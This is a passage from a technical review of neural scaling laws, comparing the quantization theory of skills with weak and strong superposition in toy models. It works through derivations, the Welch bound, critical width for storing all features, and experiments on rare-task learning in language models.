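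This is weak confirmation. The exponent of 0.083 describes the whole mean loss, much like Kaplan's 0.076, whereas the theory's power law applies only to the part above the floor. If we use Chinchilla's corrected exponent of 0.348 instead, quantum frequencies should fall as 1/rank^1.35, which is also within 0.2 of the measured figure, so we cannot use the clusters to choose between two very different estimates of the parameter exponent. The clustered tokens were also all ones that a small model already predicted well, so the clusters describe skills it had learned, while the theory attributes the reducible loss to skills it had not learned.

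### The same sum with different units

Apart from the floor and the constant in front, the loss from omitted features and the loss from unlearned quanta are the same sum:

(4/3) Σ_{i>m} p_i and (b − a) Σ_{k>q} p_k

This is why Liu and colleagues say that models based on discrete skills give the same result as their weak-superposition regime. The two accounts differ in what the terms stand for and in what sets the cut-off.

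A feature is a direction in the hidden state, while a quantum is a computation that may read many directions and involve several layers. The cut-off equals the width m in the toy model and N/C in the quantization theory, where N is proportional to the square of the width at fixed depth. Doubling the width therefore makes room for twice as many features but four times as many quanta. At fixed depth, the width exponent of the loss is α − 1 under weak superposition and 2(α − 1) under the quantization theory. If α = 1.5 in both cases, doubling the width cuts the loss from omitted features by a factor of about 1.4 and the loss from unlearned quanta by a factor of 2.

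If capacity is counted in parameters and skills can occupy weights anywhere in the network, a model's shape should matter little at a fixed parameter count, as Kaplan and colleagues found. But the theory assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, and doesn't explain why this should hold for both a fact and an algorithm. If rarer quanta tended to need more parameters, the exponent would be smaller than α − 1.

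The theories also differ in how they treat inputs that depend on several units. In the toy model, many features can be active at once and their squared errors add up, so the sum over omitted features needs no further assumption. The basic version of the quantization theory assumes that each prediction needs at most one quantum. The smooth curves for single tokens suggest that this assumption is usually false.

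Both accounts can also be true of the same network. The quantization theory does not specify how a network represents what it has learned, so a model could lack many skills and still store its features in overlapping directions. The two are competing explanations only of where most of the reducible loss comes from.

### Revisions to the theory

Later work has mostly kept the power-law list of skills but changed the explanation of how a network learns them. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization theory predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, as it did on the parity task. For the Pythia models, the theory instead overestimates the step exponent. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies a step exponent of 0.077, but Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06.

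*Physics of Skill Learning* offers an alternative called the Domino model, in which a network starts learning each skill only when it has finished the previous one. This makes the step exponent equal to the parameter exponent, which, according to the paper, is closer to published results. Both models still have the problem described at the start of this section, because they predict a parameter exponent of zero at α = 1, which clearly disagrees with observation. The paper also proposes a model based on geometry that gives more realistic exponents in that case.

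*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives the quantization theory as a limiting case of a broader model of data. In another limit of that model, the loss depends on how finely a network can approximate the data distribution. The model suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than one at a time. That fits the gradual improvement on most Pythia tokens better than the original all-or-nothing assumption does.

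Another weak point is the assumption that skills are independent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that skills may build on one another. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) contrasts Hutter's learner with one that has to infer the rules of a layered grammar. In the standard version of that grammar, the error follows an S-shaped curve as data accumulate, with a drop at a characteristic dataset size, rather than a power law. So if skills depend on one another, their frequencies alone are not enough to predict a learning curve.

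### Do small models leave out rare tasks?

All these accounts imply that a small model will lack the rarest things a large one has learned. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They started from the Chinchilla law, in which a model with N parameters keeps an excess loss of A/N^α_N however much data it sees. A sufficiently larger model can go below that level with finite data, so it must have learned something the smaller one never would. They give the exponent as 0.46, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 0.339, but the argument only needs it to be positive. The argument extrapolates a fitted formula to infinite data, and it does not identify what the smaller model is missing.

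The gap has two possible causes. The small model may lack the capacity for rare tasks because more useful ones fill it. Or it may have the capacity but train on rare tasks too seldom to learn them, because training on other tasks erases what it learned from one example before the next appears. The omission formula describes only the first case.

Huang and colleagues first studied a toy network that learns 32 regression tasks of different frequencies through a shared hidden layer. Each task requires several features of decreasing importance. They defined a feature's utility as its importance within the task multiplied by the task's frequency, and proved that the best network of width m keeps the m features with the highest utility. The loss on each task is then the summed importance of its omitted features, which is the omission formula with utility in place of frequency. Trained networks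 matched this prediction, and training them up to ten times longer did not help, which is good evidence that they lacked room for the omitted features.

The network is linear, though, so superposition could not have helped it, and it had to omit features when its width was limited. A network with a nonlinear output might have kept some of the features this one dropped.

Huang and colleagues next separated the effect of capacity from that of the training signal. They withheld the rarest task for a fixed number of steps and then presented it in a single concentrated batch, choosing the batch size so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Networks of every width retained less of the rare task after longer gaps, so capacity alone did not determine the outcome. The effect was much stronger in narrow networks, which learned the task briefly after each batch and then lost it as training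 on frequent tasks resumed, while wide networks retained enough to build on at the next batch.

In this toy model, the two causes are linked. Frequent tasks change the weights only to the extent that the network has not yet learned them. Once a wide network has learned them, they change the weights less, and the traces of rare tasks survive. A narrow network never fully learns the frequent tasks, so training on them continues to change the weights and overwrites any dimension that has come to represent a rare task. The network reliably keeps a rare feature only if its utility exceeds that of the least useful common feature it stores.

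Huang and colleagues then trained language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using the architecture and data of OLMo, an open model family. Training ran for about 50,000 steps on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted examples of one of two artificial tasks into the ordinary text. The tasks used 100 arbitrary tokens that each stood for a hidden number. One task was to judge whether one number was smaller than another, and the other was to add two numbers and keep the last two digits. The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

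Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. They also solved examples not seen in training, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. On the addition task, only the larger models generalised, and only when the task was relatively frequent.

Either cause would make small models fail on rare tasks first, because a more frequent task both ranks higher in the competition for room and provides a stronger training signal. We therefore can't identify the cause from this pattern alone. The experiment with gaps, which Huang and colleagues repeated here, is more informative. They inserted one example every batch, 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches, keeping the total number of examples the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones raised the loss on the task. Larger models also retained more between insertions.

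Gradient measurements support the same conclusion. In the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the gradient from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the direction that would improve the task in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09. In the one-billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero, with a spread of 0.02. Ordinary training therefore disturbed the task far more in the small model. Part of the difference may be geometric, since random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, and the small model has a width of 192, compared with 2,048 for the large one.

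For language models, the study is stronger evidence that the training signal was too weak than that the models lacked capacity. The models represented the comparison task along a single direction, which requires little capacity even at a width of 192. At the lowest frequency, a model saw only about 5,000 examples during training, each roughly once, so longer training might have changed the outcome. Huang and colleagues did not test models trained for much longer than usual, and they present their account as complementary to explanations based on what a network can represent. They also cite concurrent work by Marek and colleagues, who found that models forget earlier tasks when little spare capacity remains, which suggests that the effects of capacity and retention are hard to separate in practice.

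None of the OLMo experiments measured how the total loss from unlearned tasks changes with width, so they do not test α_m = α − 1. The results with gaps do show that frequency rank alone does not determine what a small model leaves out. The model can learn one task and fail to learn another with the same frequency, depending on how their examples are spread through training.

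## Loss from overlapping features: strong superposition

Liu and colleagues still measured some loss when a network stored every feature. This loss comes from interference between overlapping directions. They argue that the interference is inversely proportional to width, for a geometric reason that has little to do with how often each feature occurs.

### From a leak to a squared overlap

If only feature j is active, at strength v, the toy model's output for an absent feature i reduces to

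y_i = ReLU((W_i · W_j) v + b_i)

The correct output is zero. Without the ReLU and the bias, the error would be (W_i · W_j) v. The squared error, averaged over the possible strengths, is (4/3)(W_i · W_j)². Halving an overlap therefore cuts its contribution to the loss to a quarter.

Every absent feature picks up a leak of this kind, and the active feature has an error of its own. If each input contains exactly one active feature, and that feature is j with probability p_j, the loss is

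L = Σ_j p_j ⟨ (ReLU(‖W_j‖² v + b_j) − v)² + Σ_{i≠j} ReLU((W_i · W_j) v + b_i)² ⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over v. In the experiments the number of active features varied from input to input, but Liu and colleagues found that the average number did not affect the exponent. They could not solve for the W and b that minimise this expression. Their argument instead concerns how its terms change with width.

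### How small the overlaps can be

Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along one of them, the overlap is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/m. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m in absolute value, which is 0.1 at a width of 100 and 0.05 at a width of 400.

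A trained network might arrange its directions better than chance would. A short proof in Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, limits how much better. Write the dot products of all pairs among ν unit vectors in a table with ν rows and ν columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to ν. At most m of them are nonzero, because the vectors lie in m dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and this total is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at ν/m each. It is then ν²/m. Subtract the ν diagonal ones, divide by the ν(ν − 1) remaining entries, and the smallest possible mean squared overlap is

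κ² = (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

The largest overlap in a set cannot be smaller than the root mean square overlap, so it is at least κ, a limit known as the Welch bound. For six vectors in three dimensions, κ² is 0.2 and κ is 0.447, the value that the icosahedron reaches.

For ν = 1,000, the bound and the random value are already close:

| Width | Smallest possible mean squared overlap, κ² | Random directions, 1/m |
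|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

When features far outnumber dimensions, even a perfect arrangement lowers their average overlap by only a few per cent, so training barely affects how this average scales. However, the bound counts every pair of features equally, while the loss gives more weight to frequent features.

### Why the ReLU and the bias leave the exponent alone

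Small overlaps alone do not make storing all the features worthwhile. With 1,000 features and a width of 100, one active feature at strength 1 causes 999 false readings, whose squares average 0.01. The total squared error is about 10, while dropping the feature would give an error of only 1. Shi and colleagues derive the same ratio, n/m, when they compare a linear readout along the model's own directions with the best possible linear readout, for equally frequent features. The nonlinear output therefore has to remove nearly all of the interference.

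As with the pentagon, the ReLU removes only the negative false readings, and in a large set of features many are positive. The squared length of the sum of n unit vectors is at least zero, so their average overlap cannot fall below −1/(n − 1). For 1,000 features this limit is −0.001, while typical overlaps at a width of 100 are a hundred times larger in magnitude, so roughly half of them must be positive.

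A negative bias removes most of the false readings that overlaps cause. Suppose that the overlaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and that every row has length 1. The best common bias is then about −0.245. Only about seven of the 999 absent features still give a false reading, and their squared errors add up to 0.014. The bias also lowers the active feature's output from 1 to 0.755, which adds 0.060. The total squared error is 0.074, about a fourteenth of the loss from dropping the feature. At a width of 400, the overlaps and the best bias are half as large. Every error halves, so the total squared error falls to a quarter of its previous value, 0.0185.

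The same reasoning works at any width. If the overlaps and the bias both shrink as 1/√m, so does each error, and each squared error shrinks as 1/m. The ReLU and the bias change the law's constant factor but not its exponent. Guo and colleagues later used a similar argument to derive the 1/m law for equally frequent features, treating the interference as normally distributed.

If all directions are spread evenly, the loss also doesn't depend on how often each feature occurs. Each feature causes the same average error c/m when active, so the loss is Σ_j p_j c/m, which equals c/m for any probabilities p_j that add up to 1. This is why the exponent can be the same for very different data.

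The argument requires the bias to be small compared with the strength of an active feature. With 10,240 features and a width of 8, the same calculation gives a best bias of about −1.1. That would reduce the output for a feature of average strength to zero, so very narrow networks may not follow the law.

### Exponents in the trained networks

In the large networks with strong superposition, Liu and colleagues measured the following width exponents.

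| Feature frequencies | Width exponent | Widths in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.01 ± 0.05 | 8 to 1,024 |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 32 to 1,024 |
| Linear decline | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 32 to 1,024 |

The contrast with weak superposition is clearest for the exponential frequencies. Under weak superposition, the loss from omitted features was far from a power law, but when all features are stored, a single straight line with a slope of 1.01 fits the loss over the whole range.

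For the other two frequency curves, Liu and colleagues left out the two narrowest widths and fitted only the part that looked straight. The size of the bias is a likely reason for a bend at those widths, though it does not explain why the exponential case has no bend. The exponent for linearly declining frequencies is also below 1 by about twice its stated uncertainty. Random directions would not explain this, since under the exact formula κ² falls slightly faster than 1/m as the width approaches the number of features. The agreement with 1/m is good evidence that the exponent hardly depends on the frequencies, and somewhat weaker evidence that the exponent is exactly 1.

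In the small networks, which had 1,000 features, the width exponent under strong superposition stayed near 1 for α from 0 to about 1.5. Over the same range, the omission formula would give results from almost no decline in loss to an exponent of 0.5.

### Equal angles and the two groups of features

To check whether overlaps behave as the argument requires, Liu and colleagues compared the weights with an ideal arrangement called an equiangular tight frame. "Equiangular" means that every pair of directions has the same absolute overlap, and "tight" means that the directions cover the space evenly, so their squared projections onto any line add up to the same total. Any tight frame of unit vectors has the smallest possible mean squared overlap. An equiangular one also makes the largest overlap as small as the Welch bound allows.

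Such a frame can contain at most m(m + 1)/2 directions. The pairwise products of each direction's coordinates form a symmetric m × m matrix. Equal angles make these matrices linearly independent, and at most m(m + 1)/2 symmetric m × m matrices can be independent. The limit is 6 in three dimensions, 1,275 in fifty and 5,050 in a hundred, though for many widths no frame reaches it.

In the strongly superposed networks, row lengths fell into two groups, one peaking slightly below 1 and the other above it. Few rows had a length of exactly 1, so Liu and colleagues call a feature strongly represented if its row is longer than 1 and weakly represented if it is shorter. The longer rows mostly belonged to the more frequent features.

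The number of strongly represented features far exceeded m and grew roughly as m²/2, close to the limit for an equiangular frame, until every feature was strongly represented. The mean squared overlap among these features was close to κ². Liu and colleagues also measured how much the absolute overlaps varied, since they would all be equal in a perfect equiangular frame. In most networks they varied much less than among random directions, especially when the features had similar frequencies. When the frequencies fell steeply, they sometimes varied more. The weakly represented features had larger overlaps, with mean squares above 1/m and in some cases near 1. Some of these hardly fell as the networks widened.

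These measurements support the central step of the argument, because the overlaps of the frequent features shrink as 1/m. The explanation for the two groups is less secure. Liu and colleagues suggest that when there are more than about m²/2 features, the remaining ones cannot join the nearly perpendicular arrangement and so must have larger overlaps. But the limit of m(m + 1)/2 applies to directions at exactly equal angles, which small overlaps do not require. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m however many there are, so geometry alone does not force any feature into large overlaps. Row length may also be a poor general sign of how well a network represents a feature. When Guo and colleagues made feature frequencies mildly uneven in the same toy model, the more frequent features had slightly shorter rows, even though they took up more of the space and had less interference.

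### Steep frequencies

When α is above about 1.5, the exponent in strongly superposed networks rises above 1. Liu and colleagues explain this with the same two groups. The m²/2 or so strongly represented features have squared overlaps of order 1/m, so they contribute a loss proportional to 1/m. The weakly represented ones crowd into a small part of the space. There they overlap little with the strong group, but heavily with one another. In the worst case their errors do not shrink with width at all, and their contribution depends only on how often they are active:

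Σ_{i>m²/2} p_i ∝ (m²/2)^−(α−1) ∝ 1/m^(2(α−1))

This is the omission sum again, with the cut-off at m²/2 instead of m. The number of well-stored features now grows with the square of the width, so the exponent doubles from α − 1 to 2(α − 1). It equals 1 at α = 1.5 and 2 at α = 2. The measured exponents roughly followed whichever of the two was larger:

α_m ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

The sum of the two contributions, A/m + B/m^(2(α−1)), gives a different exponent from this rule. At large widths the faster-falling term becomes negligible, so the sum falls with the smaller exponent, min{1, 2(α − 1)}. For example, with A = B = 1 and a width of m = 100, the terms are 0.01 and 0.001 when α = 1.75, so the exponent is close to 1, whereas the rule gives 1.5. When α = 1.2, they are 0.01 and 0.158, so the exponent is close to 0.4, whereas the rule gives 1.

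Liu and colleagues reconcile the two by treating the division of the loss as a result of training. They suggest that as α increases, training does more to reduce the errors of the most frequent features, so the rare ones account for most of the remaining loss. In effect, the network ends up with whichever source of loss falls faster.

Spreading the feature directions evenly gives a loss proportional to 1/m whatever the feature frequencies, and a network can always use that arrangement. A well-trained network's loss should therefore not fall more slowly than 1/m over a long range of widths. This makes 1 a lower limit on the exponent and rules out the value of 0.4 at α = 1.2.

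The other half requires more. For the total to fall faster than 1/m, the contribution of the frequent features must fall faster than 1/m too. The Welch bound allows this, since it restricts only an average over all pairs, and a network can give frequent features more than their share of the space. One simple way is to reserve half of the dimensions for the m/2 most frequent features, one each, and let all the others share the remaining half. The frequent features then cause no error. The others have squared overlaps of order 1/m and are active with a total frequency proportional to 1/m^(α−1), so for α above 1 the loss is proportional to

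1/m^(α−1) × 1/m = 1/m^α

The table compares the resulting exponents for a very long list of features.

| α | Omission, one feature per dimension | Plain sum of the two groups | Observed rule | Half the dimensions reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For α between 1 and 2, the reserved arrangement has a larger exponent than the rule gives, so the rule cannot describe the best possible arrangement at large widths. It describes what trained networks reached at the widths tested, either because training did not find better arrangements or because those arrangements help little until networks are much wider. At α = 1 or below, reserving dimensions helps little and the exponent stays close to 1. Language is near this range, since its token frequencies have an α of about 1.

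Liu and colleagues tested their explanation further by training new networks with 1,000 features and widths from 50 to 150. Once the width m reaches 45, m²/2 exceeds the number of features, so every feature could be strongly represented and the exponent should return to 1 for all values of α. The exponent was again near 1 for α below 1.5, but it still rose above 1 for larger α, though it stayed below 2(α − 1). Weakly represented features therefore cannot be the whole reason for the larger exponents. The two widest networks in the original set, at 63 and 100, also exceeded a width of 45, so the sum over weakly represented features should not have applied to them either.

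Liu and colleagues call the two-group picture oversimplified. They think the space a feature occupies probably decreases continuously with its frequency, so that a loss weighted towards frequent features can fall faster than the average squared overlap. They describe the max rule as an observation and say they cannot predict where the exponent changes from one value to the other. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the 1/m prediction depends on the feature distribution as well as the geometry.

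### Averaging also gives 1/m

Averaging can also produce an inverse law, without interference. Suppose k units in a network estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a mean square of e². When the network averages their outputs, the errors partly cancel, and the mean squared error falls to e²/k. If k grows in proportion to the width m, the loss is proportional to 1/m. A related argument applies when the dataset is fixed and the network becomes very wide (the variance-limited regime).

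Liu and colleagues attribute an explanation of this kind to *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with their paper. The resource model treats neurons as a supply that a network divides among subtasks. In the main experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons learned to compute x² from x, under a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Increasing the task's importance relative to the penalty made the network use more neurons. Over many training runs, the error was roughly proportional to 1/N_u, where N_u is the number of neurons in use. Most other functions that Song and colleagues tried gave the same exponent, usually after a faster initial decline in error.

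Song and colleagues then trained networks to square two separate inputs at once. As the networks used more neurons, the ratio of neurons serving one subtask to those serving the other stayed constant. If every subtask keeps a fixed share of the neurons and its error is inversely proportional to the number it has, the total error is also proportional to 1/N_u. To compare this with language models, they assumed that the number of useful neurons and the depth both grow in proportion to width. The number of parameters then grows as the cube of the width, which gives a parameter exponent of 1/3, close to Chinchilla's 0.339. They acknowledge that the match could be a coincidence. Under the same assumptions, widening a network without deepening it would give an exponent of 1/2, if the network is already deep enough.

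Song and colleagues concluded that averaging did not occur in their experiment, and left the cause of the 1/N_u law open. They matched neurons into pairs that could each compute x² and compared the errors of these pairs. Most of the errors were almost perfectly correlated or anticorrelated, whereas the averaging argument needs them to be independent. Liu and colleagues' description of units performing the same task with independent noise therefore fits the general averaging argument better than it fits Song and colleagues' findings.

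The experiments also had nearly opposite conditions. In the parallel task, Song and colleagues saw no superposition. Each neuron served one input, the other, or neither. They suggest this was because the network was large relative to its task. Its error fell as more neurons contributed to computations that others already performed. In the strongly superposed toy model, features outnumber dimensions, and the error falls because added dimensions reduce interference between features.

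Both mechanisms can produce an exponent of 1, so measuring that exponent does not distinguish them. The overlap account also predicts that the mean squared overlap between stored directions falls as 1/m, which one can check in the weights. The averaging account instead predicts that many units perform the same function with independent errors.

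## What decides whether all features are stored

The 1/m law requires a network that stores every feature, and Liu and colleagues obtained one by pulling every row of W towards length 1. Guo and colleagues trained the same toy model without that pull, using an ordinary optimiser and no weight decay. They found that a narrow network stores only some of its features, even when all are equally frequent, while a wide one stores them all.

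### Rows that shrink to nothing

The main experiment had n = 10,000 features, all equally frequent, with an average of E = 50 active in each input. Every row started as a random direction of length 1, so the network stored every feature before training began. At small widths, some rows kept lengths of order 1 during training, and the rest shrank almost to zero. Since the features were interchangeable, nothing in the data determined which ones the network dropped. At large widths, all the rows ended up with nearly the same length.

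To count the stored features without choosing a threshold, Guo and colleagues used the ratio

r = (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴

If k rows have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. They call the state with r below n partial representation and the state with r = n full representation. As the width grew, r/n rose continuously until it reached 1 at the critical width, m*. The loss fell slowly with width below m* and roughly as 1/m above it. r was larger than m at every width, so even the networks that had dropped most of their features stored the rest in superposition.

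### The price of storing a feature

Guo and colleagues could not solve for the best weights exactly, so they compared simplified arrangements, a method they call the partial random projection approximation. In each arrangement, r features have equal biases and rows of equal length, and the other n − r rows are zero. The loss here is the average per feature, so it must be multiplied by n to compare it with the losses in earlier sections.

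A dropped feature costs its average squared value, (4/3)E/n, apart from a negligible correction. A stored feature suffers interference from the other stored features that are active. This is a sum of many small contributions, which the approximation treats as normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of

E_r × (4/3) × (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

Here E_r is the number of active stored features, which averages rE/n, and 4/3 is the mean squared strength. The last factor, the Welch bound, is the smallest possible mean squared overlap and is close to 1/m when r is much larger than m. The approximation therefore assumes that training arranges the directions as evenly as possible. Guo and colleagues checked this assumption with a variant of the network in which all rows had to have the same length. The mean squared overlap reached the bound at every setting they tested.

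For each r, they chose the row length and bias that minimised the loss, then chose the best r between m and n. The result simplifies when E is large but much smaller than m, and m is much smaller than n. Absent features then outnumber active ones by about n/E to one, so the bias has to remove nearly all the false readings. The chance that normally distributed interference exceeds β standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−β²/2). Setting β² = 2 ln(n/E) reduces that chance to about E/n.

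The same bias also lowers the reading of every active feature by β standard deviations. Longer rows can compensate on average, but a single stretching factor cannot be right for both weak and strong activations. The part of the squared error that remains is σ²/(4/3), where σ² = 1/3 is the variance of the strengths, so a quarter of it remains. With all features stored, the variance of the interference is (4/3)E/m, and the loss per feature is

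(E/n) × (1/4) × 2 log(n/E) × (4/3)E/m = (2σ²E²/(mn)) log(n/E)

The activation density E enters twice, because a larger E makes each feature active more often and exposes it to more interference when it is active.

### The critical width

Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, while storing one gets cheaper as the network widens. The two costs are equal when

(4/3)E/n = (2σ²E²/(mn)) log(n/E)

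which gives m = ½ E log(n/E). With n = 10,000 and E = 50, the logarithm is 5.3 and the width is about 132.

This compares storing everything with storing nothing, but a network can also store a fraction f of its features. Each stored feature then meets interference proportional to f, so the total cost of the stored features is proportional to f². Write U for the cost of a dropped feature and K/m for the cost of a stored one under full representation. The loss is

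L = f² K/m + (1 − f) U

and it is smallest at f = mU/(2K), or at f = 1 if that value exceeds 1. Full representation therefore begins at

m* = 2K/U = E log(n/E)

This is about 265, twice the earlier estimate, because each newly stored feature also disturbs all the others. Substituting the best f into the loss gives U(1 − m/(2m*)) below the critical width and U m*/(2m) above it. The two curves meet at U/2 with the same slope.

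| Width | Features stored | Loss relative to U | Local width exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,900 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 3,800 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 7,500 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 265 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.13 | 1 |

In the trained networks with these settings, Guo and colleagues classed widths of 350 and above as full representation. The formula therefore gives about the right size, but its constant is unreliable. The derivation requires interference to be small compared with the average strength of 1, but at a width of 265 its standard deviation is about 0.5. The formula also predicts that m* rises when activation strengths vary more, but in the experiments it fell. The full approximation, minimised numerically, predicts this trend correctly. The dependence on E log(n/E) has better support, because the measured transitions for different values of E lined up once Guo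 and colleagues divided the widths by this quantity.

To tell whether a network has dropped some features, one has to look at its weights, because the shape of the loss curve is not enough. Guo and colleagues also trained the variant with equal row lengths, and another with fixed random directions in which only a shared length and a shared bias could change. Neither can drop some features and keep others, yet both had loss curves with a similar bend. At small widths, interference overwhelms the readings of such a network, so its loss is lowest when it keeps all its outputs small, and that loss is nearly as high as if it had dropped every feature.

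### The symmetric solution

Both limits of the loss were known before anyone described the transition. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) solved the toy model for equally frequent features by assuming the network treats them all alike. Their version used separate matrices to compress and restore the input. In large trained networks, they found that every feature had nearly the same gain (the factor that multiplies its own value), the same negative bias and the same amount of roughly normally distributed interference. The loss then depends only on those three numbers, and the limited rank of the product of the two matrices sets a minimum for the interference.

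To show that no other detail matters, they built weights by hand from a regular pattern of +1s and −1s that reaches this minimum. The matrix looks like a Persian rug when plotted as an image. They tuned only the gain and bias, and its loss matched that of trained networks.

For rare features, each active with probability p, Cowsik and colleagues showed that the loss per feature is proportional to p in very narrow networks and to p²n/m in wider ones, up to logarithmic factors. Since p = E/n, the second expression equals E²/(mn), the same dependence Guo and colleagues found. Cowsik and colleagues proved that replacing the ReLU with any function that acts on each feature separately, or that selects which readings to keep, would improve the loss by at most a constant factor, again up to logarithms.

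The assumption of equal treatment rules out partial representation from the start, but it is less clear whether narrow networks satisfy that assumption. With 128 features, Cowsik and colleagues saw the gains differ most when both the width and p were small. They attributed this to the small number of features, because the differences faded as they increased n. Guo and colleagues still saw two distinct groups with 10,000 features. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. One possible explanation is that Cowsik and colleagues tested few networks in the relevant range, because their experiments covered all widths up to n. At p = 0.005, the formula for m* puts partial representation at widths below about 3% of n.

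### The link to compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of linear measurements. If k of the n numbers are nonzero, on the order of k log(n/k) random measurements are enough. Guo and colleagues point out that their critical width has the same form, with E in place of k and the m entries of the hidden state as the measurements.

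The logarithm reflects how hard it is to identify which features are active. There are about 2^450 ways to choose 50 features out of 10,000, and the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features out of n grows roughly as k log(n/k). In the toy model, the same logarithm comes from the bias, which has to separate a few active features from many absent ones.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves a related result for the toy model's own readout. If every active feature has strength 1 and the directions are spread evenly enough, a single ReLU step identifies exactly which features are active, with high probability, as long as the expected number of active features, E, is at most of order m/log n. The width m must therefore be at least of order E log n, which is close to the critical width when E is much smaller than n. This guarantee covers typical inputs, but to cover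 every possible combination of active features, the paper's results for equiangular frames allow only about √m of them at once.

Above the threshold, the standard decoding methods in compressed sensing solve an optimisation problem for each input and can recover the strengths exactly. The toy model instead takes one linear step followed by a ReLU, and Cowsik and colleagues stress that this leaves an error in the strengths even when the network has found the right features. The 1/m law therefore depends on the simple readout as well as on the geometry of the directions. The loss could fall much faster with a more powerful decoder applied to the same hidden state.

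### Uneven frequencies

When Guo and colleagues made the frequencies proportional to 1/rank^α, the critical width rose with α. Narrow networks tended to keep the frequent features, and the rare ones were the last to gain a direction as the width increased. Dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss, because the added loss is proportional to the feature's frequency. But if the network stores it, other active features can cause false readings of it, however rare it is. A more negative bias limits the loss from these false readings but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension, the ReLU removed every false reading, so rarity was no reason to drop a feature.

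Although a larger α delays full representation, it also lowers the loss. The approximation misses this effect in wide networks because it treats all stored features alike, so it depends only on their average frequency. Guo and colleagues measured how much of the hidden space each feature occupies, giving each a score between 0 and 1, with the scores summing to the width m. A feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to roughly the inverse of its score. With 10,000 equally frequent features and a width of 1,000, every score is 0.1. With α = 0.2, frequent features scored higher and so had less interference. A calculation that assumes slightly uneven frequencies predicted the direction of this change but overestimated its size, because the frequencies were more uneven than that, with the most frequent feature about five times as common as the average.

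The transition is clear only up to α of about 1. At α = 2, row lengths varied continuously from frequent to rare features even in narrow networks, so the features could not be divided into stored and dropped. Language, with α close to 1, is at the edge of this range. An α that high is also hard to reproduce with independent features, because no feature can be active more than 100% of the time. With 10,000 features, α has to stay below 0.70 at E = 50 and below 0.995 at E = 10. There is no limit at E = 1, so Guo and colleagues used that value to test large α such as 2.

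The critical width is also larger when features tend to occur together. At E = 20, Guo and colleagues varied how much the number of active features fluctuated from input to input. With larger fluctuations, the transition occurred at larger widths and the loss increased for networks that represented all features, but it hardly changed for networks that had dropped most of them. Topics and contexts probably cause such fluctuations in real text.

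### Does the loss rise with E or with E²?

Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to the activation density E, whereas the theory predicts a nearly quadratic increase if all features are represented. They varied E from 1 to about 7.5 in networks with n = 1,000 features and a width of 63. Over that range, a proportional loss would increase by a factor of 7.5, while E² log(n/E) increases by a factor of about 40, so the logarithm cannot account for the difference.

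For networks with positive weight decay, the two accounts do not conflict, because in both the loss from dropped features is proportional to E. For networks that store every feature, they probably differ because the two experiments were run under different conditions. The theory assumes that many features are active at once. When E is well below 1, an input rarely has more than one active feature, and each active feature adds about the same error, so the loss is proportional to E. The loss increases quadratically only once active features regularly interfere with one another, and the range tested by Liu and colleagues starts where this change occurs.

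They also used α = 1, while the quadratic formula is for equal frequencies. At the top of their range, the most frequent feature is active in every input, and the ten most frequent account for 39% of all activity. A network of width 63 can give those ten features a large share of its space, which limits the interference they cause. Both effects make the increase less than quadratic, but nobody has shown that they are enough to make it proportional. An experiment with equal frequencies, no weight decay and E from well below 1 to about 50 would test the explanation.

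Liu and colleagues concluded from their measurements that activation density changes the constant in front of the power law but not its exponent. Above the critical width, this holds whether the loss rises with E or with E². But the critical width also depends on E, so E can change an exponent fitted over a fixed range of widths. For 10,000 equally frequent features and a line fitted between widths of 100 and 1,000, the simplified formula gives an exponent of 1 for E = 10, about 0.79 for E = 50 and about 0.38 for E = 200.

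This qualifies Liu and Gore's broader claim in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that details of the data affect the coefficients of scaling laws but not the exponents. They present the inverse width law as holding for large, well-trained models, so the transition does not contradict it. However, the data also determine how large a model has to be before the law applies.

### Between weak and strong superposition

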